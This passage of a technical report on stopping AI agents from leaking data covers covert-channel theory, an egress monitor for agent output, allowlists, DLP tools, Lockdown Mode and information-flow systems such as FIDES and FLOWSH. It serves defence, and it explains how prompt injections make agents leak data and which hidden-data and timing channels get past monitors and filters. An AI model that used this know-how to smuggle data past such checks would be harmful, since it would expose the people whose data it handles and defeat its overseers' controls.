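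Under the government's criteria, developers seeking a B2 rating had to search for storage channels, but they didn't have to search for timing channels until the next rating, B3. A developer could therefore leave a channel out of the B2 search by calling it a timing channel. Paxson and colleagues' limit on name lookups avoids this problem because it covers both the names and the times at which they arrive.

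### Searching with a shared resource matrix

Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, published in 1983, is a systematic way to look for channels. An analyst lists the operations that programs can perform and the shared things that those operations can read or modify. Suppose that a website records each download in a private log, and that a nightly job uses the log to update a public count. The matrix would start like this, with R for read and M for modify:

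| Operation | Private log | Public count |
|---|---|---|
| Agent downloads a file | M | |
| Nightly job updates the count | R | M |
| Visitor views the page | | R |

The log is a potential covert channel because the agent can modify it and an outsider can read it indirectly. Nobody outside the company that runs the site can read the log itself, but a visitor can read the count, which the job computes from the log. The first column shows this channel only after the analyst adds an R to its bottom cell for the visitor's indirect read.

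The analyst next dismisses cases where the two parties are already allowed to communicate, the sender and receiver are the same program, or the receiver learns nothing useful. In the remaining cases, the analyst looks for a realistic way to use the channel, because some flows that appear in a matrix can never happen in the running system.

The result depends on how much the analyst knows about the system. Gligor describes a comparison of three internal variables in Secure Xenix, a high-security version of Unix. Analysts who filled in the matrix from the reference manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another, compared with an automated analysis of the source code. Analysing source code by hand is slow, however. A related method took two programmer-years on the same system.

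Automated tools can also report far too many flows. One tool that used a different method, syntactic flow analysis, reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false alarms.

Wray proposed a second method, for timing channels, and argued, more hopefully than Lampson, that the two methods together could find every channel in a computer system. But this requires a complete account of the system's operations and shared resources, and the comparison on Secure Xenix shows how easily an analyst can lack one. The office assistant's company would find it even harder to produce one, because it doesn't have the source code of the websites and services that the assistant uses.

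### What capacity measures

A company that can't find or close every covert channel can at least estimate how much data each known one could carry. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. This definition comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) showed how to apply it to a computer with several users.

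Let X be what the sender does and Y what the observer sees. The observer starts with some uncertainty about X, which the theory calls its entropy, H(X), and measures in bits. After seeing Y, the observer has an average uncertainty of H(X|Y) left. The difference is the information that got through:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The sender can increase this amount, I(X;Y), by changing how often it takes each action. Capacity is the maximum over all such choices, C = max I(X;Y), in bits per use of the channel. Capacity in bits per second is the maximum of I(X;Y)/E(T), where E(T) is the average time per use.

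Millen illustrates this with a machine that stores a single bit. Any user's input flips the bit, and the observer can see its current value. If nobody else is active, the observer can tell whether the sender made an odd or even number of inputs, so the capacity is one bit per observation. If a third user's hidden inputs are equally likely to leave the bit flipped or unchanged, the observer learns nothing and the capacity is zero. If there is a 90% chance that those inputs leave the bit unchanged, Millen's formula gives a capacity of about 0.53 bits.

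The machine fails noninterference in all three cases, because the sender's inputs can affect what the observer sees. Noninterference guarantees zero capacity. Without it, capacity may be zero only while other users behave in a particular way. A company shouldn't rely on that, since the third user might leave or be working with the attacker. Gligor therefore recommends measuring a channel's capacity as if the sender and receiver were the computer's only users.

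### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US Department of Defense gave figures for acceptable leakage in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1985, known as the Orange Book from the colour of its cover. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets three levels:

- More than 100 bits per second is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the authors thought it wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could print them.
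- A maximum below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings, given the potentially large cost of reducing it further.
- Where possible, a system should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

Gligor calculated the capacity of two covert channels in Secure Xenix. One, based on filling an internal table of files, could carry 47.6 bits per second. The other, based on whether a directory was empty, could carry about 0.5 bits per second, which was acceptable in most settings but fast enough to need auditing.

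How much these rates matter depends on the size of the secret, because the time to send it is its length in bits divided by the rate.

| Secret | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 1 bit in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 2.6 seconds | 256 seconds, or just over 4 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Payroll file of 20,000 bytes | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 19 days |
| One megabyte (8 million bits) | 22 hours | 93 days | 2.5 years |
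| One gigabyte | 2.5 years | 254 years | About 2,500 years |

The limit of 1 bit per second protects a large database well but gives an encryption key almost no protection. Millen makes the same objection about a 512-bit key, and adds that some channels in shared hardware carry thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable. Paxson and colleagues' threshold for name lookups works out to about 0.4 bits per second for each computer and domain, which would be acceptable in most settings under the Orange Book.

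An attacker can also combine channels. Gligor advises summing the rates of channels that a sender can use in parallel, though the Orange Book didn't require it. If an attacker controlled 50 agents, each with its own channel of 1 bit per second, they could together leak a megabyte in less than two days, while one agent would need 93.

### Short secrets

A channel with a capacity of exactly zero can still leak data. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a noiseless channel in which the first bit takes 1 unit of time to send and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1), which approaches zero as n grows. The channel's capacity is zero because capacity measures this long-run rate, but a four-bit message still arrives without error in 15 units.

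If each unit lasts a second, sending a four-digit PIN, which fits into 14 bits, would take about four and a half hours, while sending a 256-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. The channel could therefore leak the PIN in practice but not the key, and its capacity of zero doesn't reflect that difference.

Moskowitz and Kang's second example is a channel that sends 100 bits perfectly in its first moment and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero. An agent's session can be similar, since it may last a few minutes and offer an attacker one good opportunity.

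Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose adding a "small message criterion" to the analysis of capacity. It specifies how long a message a system may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. A company would then base its limit on the secret it needs to protect. A limit of 100 bits per session might be fine for a customer database, but it would expose any PIN the assistant can read. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that fail once a small, fixed amount leaks from systems that fail only if data leak continuously at a high enough rate.

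### The cost of closing timing channels

Lipner (1975), in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, replied to Lampson with a scheme for closing timing channels. Each program would see only a virtual time that depended on its own activity, so it couldn't tell when another program had slowed it down. However, a user with a clock can still notice a delay by watching when results appear on a screen.

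Lipner concluded that an operating system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. Closing the remaining channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*) and might be impossible where programs share physical resources. Programs on an efficient computer share almost everything, and according to a recollection on Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, "any dynamically shared resource is a channel".

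Engineers can remove a covert channel by ending the sharing of the resource it uses, for example by giving each program a fixed portion of memory. Gligor notes that this wastes any memory a program doesn't use. Giving every agent its own computer would work in the same way, but it would do nothing about the messages the agent sends out.

Most later work accepts some leakage and tries to reduce it without slowing the system much. "Fuzzy time" adds small random errors to the clock that programs read. According to Gligor, it slowed a VAX computer by only 5% to 6%, so the performance penalty Lipner described is not always unreasonable. Designers can also delay error messages that rarely appear in normal use but that a covert channel would need constantly.

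Other measures burden honest users more. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database in which 15 users must all approve an update. A malicious program with access to secrets can signal to a less privileged user through its vote. The system can add noise to the signal by making every user reject updates at random, but honest users then have to keep retrying updates. The calculation below follows from their formulas.

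| Chance that each user rejects at random | Capacity, in bits per attempt | Average attempts before an honest update succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 30% | 0.005 | 211 |

Moskowitz and Kang propose a "pump" that passes messages from a less secret system to a more secret one. The sender needs confirmation that each message has arrived, but the timing of that confirmation could leak secrets back to the sender. The pump therefore stores each message and confirms it after a random delay based on the receiver's recent speed. They report that this does not reduce performance when the two systems work at about the same pace. They call the pump only "quasi-secure", and maintain that many practical systems can never be entirely free of covert channels.

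Millen reports that Bob Morris, asked at a workshop whether anyone uses covert channels, answered "Yes". Using one traditionally took a lot of work, though. According to Millen, an attacker had to, among other things, plant a program that could find sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly without setting off an alarm. Prompt injection makes part of this work easier, since an AI office assistant can already search for files and follow instructions in ordinary language.

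### Metere's monitor for agent output

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, applies these ideas to the messages, images and audio that agents send. Metere works for Enclawed, whose agent software includes the monitor. The monitor is for messages that carry hidden data but go to an approved destination and contain nothing a content scanner would recognise. Most of this is information hiding in Millen's terms, but Metere calls it a covert channel and reserves "side channel" for leaks through the timing, size or order of messages.

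Metere assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send, but not the computer that runs the monitor. The agent can always reveal one bit by choosing whether to send a message, so Metere aims to make leaks too slow to be useful and to measure the leakage that remains, rather than to prove that nothing can leak.

Outgoing text passes through a single checkpoint, where the monitor can rewrite, delay or cancel it. The monitor also keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination. The budget refills at a fixed rate, and once it runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. Images and audio go through separate filters unless a trusted program has signed them.

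To test the monitor, Metere wrote 15 programs that hide data in an agent's output, each with a matching decoder. In the main tests on text, each program hid random secrets in harmless messages, 20 times per setting, and its decoder tried to recover the secrets after the monitor had processed the messages. Metere then calculated the mutual information, I(X;Y), between the hidden bits and the recovered ones. This measure is more informative than whether the monitor raised an alarm, since a monitor can detect a message and still let the data through.

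With every defence switched on, the monitor reduced the measured capacity of 14 of the 15 methods to zero. The remaining method uses a property of images that the monitor can't remove without ruining the picture, so the monitor only limits its capacity, to 3 bits per image by default.

The default settings are much weaker. They block only what the monitor can remove without changing how a message reads, and record the rest, so that a new customer doesn't find legitimate messages altered. Metere reports that they reduce capacity by an average of 60.2% for text, but this average is misleading because an attacker needs only one method that works. Metere lists default results for nine text methods. The monitor stopped five completely and left four with their full capacity, although it flagged those four every time.

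Full protection again involves the trade-off Lipner described. Rounding the times when messages are sent left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Metere closed it only by releasing messages at a fixed pace, and left that defence off by default because it makes users wait.

The zeros also apply only to the methods tested, which were chosen by the person who designed the defences. Metere acknowledges that an attacker who knew the default image filter could adapt and get data past it, and invites others to add tests. Lampson's difficulty applies here too, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to hide data in ordinary language. Paxson and colleagues' limit on lookups doesn't need such a list, but Metere's budget depends on the monitor's estimate of what looks suspicious. The budget also covers only what reaches the checkpoint, and Metere notes that interactive parts of messages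 and the metadata around them need their own checkpoints.

An agent can still reveal one bit each time it decides whether to send a message, so 256 such decisions in an observer's sight could reveal up to 256 bits, the length of some encryption keys. A single bit may be enough if a rival wants to know whether the board has approved a takeover. To remove that bit, the company would have to take the decision away from the agent and have other software send a message at a set time, regardless of what the agent had read.

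## Allowlists, content inspection and removed features

Suppose the office assistant has read the payroll and now tries to post something to a website. An allowlist determines whether it may contact that site. Data-loss prevention (DLP) tools inspect the outgoing text and try to block it if it contains sensitive content. A company can also remove the assistant's ability to post anything, so there is no request to check.

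### What a network proxy can check

An allowlist works best when the agent has no other route to the network. Claude Code has an optional sandbox in which shell commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that relays traffic. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each site's hostname (such as github.com) against an allowlist that starts out empty. Anthropic contrasts the sandbox with permission rules, which software applies before a command runs, based on the command's text. The operating system enforces the sandbox while the command runs, so the limits hold even if the command does more than its name suggests.

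Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read the hostname but not the full address or the contents. A company can install a proxy that decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again. The agent's computer must then trust the proxy's certificate, which Anthropic notes complicates the setup. The proxy's operator can also see everything the agent sends, including passwords.

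If the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, it has to accept the hostname that the agent's program gives it. Anthropic warns that a program could exploit this to reach sites that aren't on the allowlist. Docker, whose software also runs agents in sandboxes, describes the weakness as inherent to this kind of proxy.

Some traffic never reaches the proxy. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so its allowlist doesn't apply to the agent's web-fetching tool or to MCP servers on the same computer. The firewall for GitHub's coding agent also doesn't cover MCP servers, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

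A company that wants a single boundary around everything an agent does has to isolate the whole agent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a way to do this in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The design blocks all traffic by default except name lookups and connections to a gateway for the agent's tools and a short list of outside hosts, typically only the one that runs the model. If a task needs the wider internet, a proxy inspects the request, which also requires approval. The permitted lookups could still carry data out unless the operator filters them too.

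A proxy can also keep some secrets away from the agent. In a design Anthropic recommends, the agent sends requests without a password or access key, and the proxy adds the credential before forwarding them. An injected instruction can't make the agent reveal a credential it never had, but this design doesn't protect data the agent needs to read, such as a payroll file.

### One list for public and confidential data

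A site is an acceptable destination for data d only if everyone who can observe what the agent sends there belongs to R(d), the set of people authorised to read d. Any site is acceptable for published software documentation, because everybody may read it, but almost no outside site is acceptable for the payroll, which only a few people in two departments may read. If an agent uses one allowlist for everything, the list can safely include only sites that are acceptable for every piece of data the agent might read, so the most confidential file determines how short the list must be.

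A practical list can be far from that, as with the one for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, its internet access is off by default after setup. A developer who turns it on can choose a preset list of about 70 domains for downloading software components, given in full in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. The list includes github.com, gitlab.com and google.com, where outsiders can have accounts. Such a list is reasonable for an agent working on an open-source program, but not for one that can also read customer records.

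Developers can also restrict Codex to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. This prevents ordinary uploads, but the address in a GET request can still carry data. GitHub lets administrators allow a particular path on a site instead of the whole domain. On a shared service, a path may correspond to a single project, so an administrator has a better chance of knowing who can read data sent there.

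*Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends strict allowlists for agents that use a web browser. In its example, an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, a sales database, may contact only Salesforce and the site the records come from. The paper argues that this prevents the agent from sending data to third-party servers, whatever instructions it encounters. The allowlist would block a server run by an attacker, but if the company shares some of its Salesforce records with customers, it wouldn't stop the agent from writing confidential data into them.

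OpenAI (2026) describes its rules for employees' use of Codex. The rules allow expected destinations, block some others, including a public text-sharing site, and require approval for unfamiliar domains. OpenAI uses a second model to approve some requests that would otherwise interrupt the user, so access to an unfamiliar domain may still depend on a model's judgement.

### How DLP tools recognise sensitive data

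DLP tools can inspect a message's content or its context, such as its size, time, source and destination. The survey *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022) and *Root causes, ongoing difficulties, proactive prevention techniques, and emerging trends* (2023) describe the main methods.

| Method | What the software does | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
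|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Looks for text in a fixed format | Card numbers and other structured identifiers | Facts without a fixed format, such as a salary described in words |
| Fingerprints | Compares messages with signatures of known confidential documents | Copies of a document or of passages from it | Reworded text, and documents that nobody has registered |
| Statistical classifiers | Estimate whether a message resembles confidential material | Some altered or new documents | Confidential facts in ordinary language |
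| Context rules | Check a transfer's size, time, source and destination | Unusual transfers, such as a large upload at night | Small transfers that look routine |

An inspection tool can compare two documents by dividing each into short, overlapping sequences and counting how many they share. If 40 of the 50 sequences in an outgoing email also occur in a confidential contract, the similarity is 80%, and the tool raises an alarm if that exceeds its threshold. Rewriting the email replaces most of the sequences, so the similarity falls even though a reader would learn the same facts.

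In *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013) tried to make fingerprints less sensitive to rewording. Their software records groups of nearby words, which needn't be adjacent, and sorts each group so that word order doesn't matter. For example, "the board approved the merger" and "the merger that the board approved" both produce the group "approved, board, merger". The software also leaves out non-confidential passages, because fingerprinting a whole document causes false alarms when a harmless message shares its standard wording.

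The method still compares words. A sentence saying that the directors have agreed to combine the two companies reveals the same secret but doesn't contain that group of words. This is a greater problem for agents than for employees who forward files, because a language model routinely rewords what it reads. An assistant asked to summarise a contract could leak its terms by mistake without repeating any of its sentences.

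Encryption defeats matching more completely, because the encrypted text shares nothing recognisable with the original. For this reason, Borders and Prakash describe DLP systems in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* as effective against accidental and plain-text leaks but "fundamentally unable to detect encrypted information flows". DLP tools also miss the hidden data that Metere's monitor is meant to catch.

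To detect a leak, a tool that recognises sensitive data also needs to check whether the recipient is authorised to read it. A company may send a card number to its payment processor, for example, but not to a stranger. *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022) reports that content-based tools are more common than context-based ones and describes them as preferable, on the grounds that protecting the data is more logical than studying its context. That argument is weaker for agents, because rewording a message can hide its content from a DLP tool but doesn't change the recipient.

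### One leak in 100,000 requests

Even an accurate data loss prevention (DLP) tool will raise mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 requests, one of which is a leak. A tool that detects 99% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests would probably catch the leak, but it would also raise about 500 false alarms.

- Expected real alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
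- Expected false alarms: 99,999 × 0.005 ≈ 500

The company gets about 500 false alarms for each real one, so about 0.2% of its alarms are real. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alarm would need about 42 hours to check them all. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the ratio. To get one false alarm for each real one, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.001%.

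The assumed rate of 0.5% is not unusually bad, since it is close to the 0.4% for Anthropic's automatic reviewer.

The tool could block flagged requests without consulting an analyst, but about 500 harmless requests would then fail. If the errors were independent, an agent that made 100 harmless requests in a session would have a 39% chance of having at least one blocked. A wrongful block may be tolerable if the agent can finish the task another way, but it would be a serious nuisance if the blocked request were an email to a customer.

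Inspecting fewer requests helps more than detecting a slightly larger share of leaks. Suppose the company can show that 90% of requests go only to people who may read all the data the agent handles. The tool can skip those and inspect only the other 10,000, which would produce about 50 false alarms, compared with about 500 if it inspected all 100,000.

The 99% detection rate is also only an average over the leaks used to test the tool, and an attacker can choose less typical ones. If the tool can't recognise a certain kind of rewording, it may miss nearly every leak that uses it.

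### Measuring how much could leave

In *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic*, Borders and Prakash (2009) measured the most information that a computer's web requests could be carrying, however the sender disguised it, rather than trying to recognise sensitive data. Paxson and colleagues' later limit on name lookups is based on the same idea.

The raw size of outgoing requests is a poor measure of how much information they could leak, because much of their content is routine. In one experiment, half an hour on a social networking site generated 1.3 megabytes of outgoing requests, enough space for about 195,000 credit card numbers. But browsers repeat much of the same information in every request, and most of the addresses they request come from links that a website has just sent them.

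A patent application filed in the same week as the 2009 conference, Borders (2009), in *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, explains how to discount the predictable part:

1. Software works out what a request should look like from earlier requests, the server's replies and the rules of HTTP. It also runs the scripts on each page, because they create many of the links.
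2. It ignores whatever matches the prediction. The browser's version, for example, counts only the first time it appears.
3. If the request follows a known link, the software counts the information needed to say which one. This is 2 bits to identify the group of links and log₂ n bits to pick one of the n links in it.
4. If the request differs from the prediction, the software adds the size of the edits needed to turn one into the other.
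5. It adds between 6 and 38 bits for the time since the previous request, since the sender could use the delay as a signal.

Suppose a user clicks one of 64 links a minute after the previous request. The choice of link counts as 2 + 6 bits and the timing as 13, so the request could have leaked at most 21 bits, or less than 3 bytes, provided that the assumptions about timing are correct.

Borders tested the software on 507,505 requests that 10 volunteers made over 30 days.

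| Way of measuring | Average size of a request |
|---|---|
| Raw size | 980 bytes |
| Ignoring expected headers only | 243 bytes |
| Ordinary compression (gzip) | 132 bytes |
| Borders's method | 15.8 bytes |

In a separate demonstration, Borders added a 100-kilobyte leak to a day's browsing. The leak was barely noticeable in a graph of the raw traffic but stood out clearly after the software removed the predictable part.

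A smaller leak could still go unnoticed. At 15.8 bytes per request, each volunteer's normal browsing could carry an average of about 27,000 bytes a day, more than enough for a 20,000-byte payroll file. Adding that file to an ordinary day's traffic would raise the total by about three-quarters. An analyst might notice the increase, but the total also varies for innocent reasons, and Borders left the choice of an alarm threshold to further research.

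The method can't measure end-to-end encrypted traffic, so a company would again need a proxy that decrypts it. It also works best when people mostly follow links. Borders and Prakash chose web traffic partly because the main content of an email is free text that software can't predict, and the 30-day test left out the text of web mail to protect the volunteers' privacy. An AI office assistant writes emails, documents and search queries, so the software would have to count most of what it sends as possible leakage, and the resulting upper limit on leakage would be valid but probably too high to be very useful.

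### What NIST asks for

The US standards agency NIST includes both blocking and measurement in Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for government systems. The boundary protection control, SC-7, requires an organisation to monitor and control communications at the system's external boundary and at important internal ones, and to route connections to outside networks through managed points such as proxies or firewalls. Under optional additions to SC-7, the organisation also blocks traffic by default and allows only exceptions, prevents exfiltration, and regularly tests whether that prevention works.

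Under SC-31, on covert channel analysis, an organisation identifies parts of the system that could serve as covert channels and estimates their maximum bandwidth. Further additions cover testing which channels are exploitable, reducing their bandwidth to a chosen limit and measuring that bandwidth in the working system. The Orange Book gave figures for acceptable leakage, but NIST lets the organisation set the limit, so it can be based on the size of the secret, as Moskowitz and Kang recommended.

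NIST also publishes baselines, standard selections of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. All three include boundary protection, and the moderate and high baselines include blocking by default. None includes covert channel analysis or the addition on preventing exfiltration. An organisation can therefore apply even the high baseline without estimating how much data its covert channels could carry.

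### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode works mostly by removing features. OpenAI says it removes some entirely because it can't give strong deterministic guarantees that data would be safe with them on.

| Feature | What happens in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT can read only stored copies of pages |
| Images in replies | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web |
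| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Programs written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't approve network access for them |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, but users can still upload files themselves |
| Apps on personal and self-serve business accounts | No live access or write actions where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow |
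| Memory, file uploads, conversation sharing and image generation | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

Stored pages offer more protection than the public-address check that ChatGPT normally uses. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so a website's operator can't learn anything from which page the agent chose. But the copies may be out of date or missing.

Lockdown Mode doesn't turn off network access in Codex if a developer has already turned it on. OpenAI keeps this access off by default in the Codex app, command-line program and editor extension, and marks the setting "Elevated Risk". But someone who enables Lockdown Mode before working on confidential code might reasonably assume that it turns network access off.

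Lockdown Mode also doesn't stop prompt injections from reaching the model. A malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer, although the instruction would have fewer ways to send the file's contents to an attacker. OpenAI says the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen" and lists the remaining risks as apps that stay enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and undiscovered techniques.

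In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way around the mode's protections through the software surrounding the model. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

### Controls that no model evaluates

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because its restrictions are deterministic and don't depend on an AI system that an attacker might fool. Willison argues that, of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out is by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. An assistant that can't contact outside websites can still summarise, compare and draft, but it has little to work with if it can't read the company's files or incoming mail.

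*Building Browser Agents* similarly argues for enforcing safety rules in the code that carries out an agent's actions. The flaw that Check Point found shows that ordinary code can fail too, but such failures are usually easier to correct than a model's errors of judgement. A developer can find the open route and close it, whereas retraining a model to reject one deceptive message doesn't ensure that it will reject the next. Fixed restrictions are therefore the better protection for the routes they cover, but they don't block routes that their developers overlooked.

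Willison also inferred from the launch that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI says it leaves the mode off by default because it removes features. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described the mode as worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle, but "not meant for everyone".

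In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT could still compare two uploaded quotes from moving companies for the employee planning the relocation. It couldn't check either company's current prices online, and on a personal account it might be unable to save the comparison to a shared drive. Personal users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and an employee who needs those prices may well do so in the chat that already contains the confidential files.

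## Policies that follow the data and check observed effects

Lockdown Mode cuts off live web pages in every chat, even those with nothing confidential. Information-flow control (IFC) makes such restrictions depend on the data. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from it, and checks the label before the data reaches a sink. The office assistant could then look up a moving company's prices and lose access to the company's site only after opening the payroll. Unlike a permission label, which applies to a tool, these labels apply to data, so the software can allow one use of a tool and block another.

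### Denning's lattice and sets of readers

Dorothy Denning gave IFC its standard mathematical form in 1976. Her model has objects that hold information, processes that move it, a set of labels, a rule for when data may flow from one label to another, and an operation that gives the label of combined data. Under mild assumptions, the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a *join*, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

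The simplest lattice has two labels, public and secret, and their join is secret. This is too coarse for an office, where the payroll and a legal file are both secret but have different readers. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a finer lattice, in which the label of data d is R(d), the set of people allowed to read it. A smaller set is more restrictive, and the join of two sets is their intersection.

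Suppose A, B and C may read file x, while B, C and D may read file y. An assistant summarises both files in one document. The label of the summary is

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A must not read the summary because it could reveal something about y, and D must not because it could reveal something about x. The label {B} would also be safe, but it would exclude C unnecessarily. Sending the summary leaks nothing if every observer is B or C. This is the earlier test that O(a,e) must be a subset of R(d). IFC adds a way to work out R(d) for data that nobody has labelled by hand, such as a summary the agent has just written.

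Many systems attach a second label for integrity, which marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is also untrusted. Prompt injections arrive in data from outsiders, so software can guard against them by refusing a risky action whenever untrusted data may have influenced the decision to take it.

In an ordinary program, an analyst can trace which inputs affect which outputs. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, which mixes everything it reads. The usual solution is to label the model's output with the join of all the labels in its context.

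### FIDES and CaMeL

If a single untrusted email changes the label of the whole context, the agent soon can't do much. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, postpones this by hiding data from the model:

1. A tool returns a result with labels attached.
2. If a part of the result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
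3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask a separate model, which has no tools, to extract something from it.
4. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels of the call and its arguments against a policy. For an email, everyone who will receive it must be an authorised reader of the contents.

An agent can forward three emails this way without reading any of them. If it has to decide something, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, the separate model can be limited to answering yes or no. A policy may accept that answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit.

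Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of attacks in four simulated workplaces. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an agent with no protection, and none succeeded once FIDES enforced its policies. The policies stopped the attacks even without hidden variables, but completion of tasks in the messaging app Slack fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. Hiding data in variables raised it to 47.6%. On travel tasks, completion was lower with the variables (41%) than without them (73%), because GPT-4o often misused them. A stronger model, o1, completed 68% of the travel tasks with variables.

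The zero depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company can't know which fields future attacks will use, so it would have to label more cautiously, and its agents would presumably complete fewer tasks.

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside content, and a second model without tools interprets that content as the program runs. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it (Girrens and Wang, *SPA*, 2026), and each tool has its own policy for checking that record. These policies can express rules that a lattice can't, but the protection depends on someone writing every policy correctly.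 *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox that permits email. The sandbox can't stop an injected instruction from putting sensitive data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check where the data came from before each call.

CaMeL's plan can't change in response to what a tool returns. FIDES lets the agent read a variable and replan, but then restricts what it may do. Girrens and Wang built a system that, like CaMeL, fixes the plan in advance. Turning on its information-flow control cut attack success on AgentDojo to zero but lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on information from outsiders. For example, paying an invoice means using an account number that a supplier sent.

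Counting only completed tasks may be unfair to IFC, since a company running the unprotected agent would probably want a person to approve the agent's riskier actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the approvals an agent needs. On AgentDojo, even basic IFC reduced approvals by up to a third without lowering task completion. The paper also lets the agent ask the user to *endorse* untrusted data. If a harmless email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

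FIDES enforces *explicit secrecy*, a weaker guarantee than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers the data that a tool call carries, but not what an observer can learn from which calls the agent makes. An agent can therefore satisfy it and still leak payroll information, for example by fetching a weather page because of something in the payroll. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because noninterference would effectively bar the agent from any publicly visible action after using a tool that may read secrets.

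Checking a call in advance also requires knowing what the call will do. In the model behind FIDES, each tool has a specification of everything it may read and write. This is practical for a mail tool, whose arguments include the recipients. It is much harder for the shell, the command line through which coding agents do most of their work. One short command can start a downloaded script that opens any file and contacts any site, so an accurate specification would have to cover every possible read and write.

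### FLOWSH, step by step

FLOWSH (Kim and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere, November 2026) handles this by monitoring what a command does and holding back its effects until a check has passed.

1. The agent passes a command to FLOWSH, along with the label of its own context. FLOWSH runs the command in a sandbox whose only route to the network is a proxy.
2. A monitor in the operating system records every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens for reading. If the monitor loses a record, FLOWSH assumes that the command may have read any file and applies the most restrictive label.
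3. The proxy records every site the command connects to, because what a site sends back can influence what the command does next.
4. FLOWSH joins the labels of all these inputs into one label for the command, and updates it as the command runs.
5. Before the proxy forwards a request, FLOWSH checks the current label against the destination. If the policy forbids the flow, the proxy doesn't send the request. The agent can then ask the user to approve that destination for another attempt.
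6. FLOWSH holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command ends, then checks them against the final label. If the policy forbids any of them, the user approves or rejects the whole set, since applying only some could leave the files inconsistent.
7. FLOWSH stores the label with each changed file and attaches it to the command's output. A command that reads the file next month, in a new session, inherits the restriction.

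FLOWSH can leave checking file changes until the end because it can still discard them. It has to check requests one by one, including those that only read a page, because it can't take back data that a server has already received.

The label of a command is the join of four things: the label of the agent's context, the label of any hidden variables the agent passes in, the labels of all the files the command accessed, and the labels of all the sites it connected to. In symbols, for a command c that accesses the files F(c) and connects to the sites E(c):

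ℓ(c) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(f) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(e), for all f in F(c) and all e in E(c)

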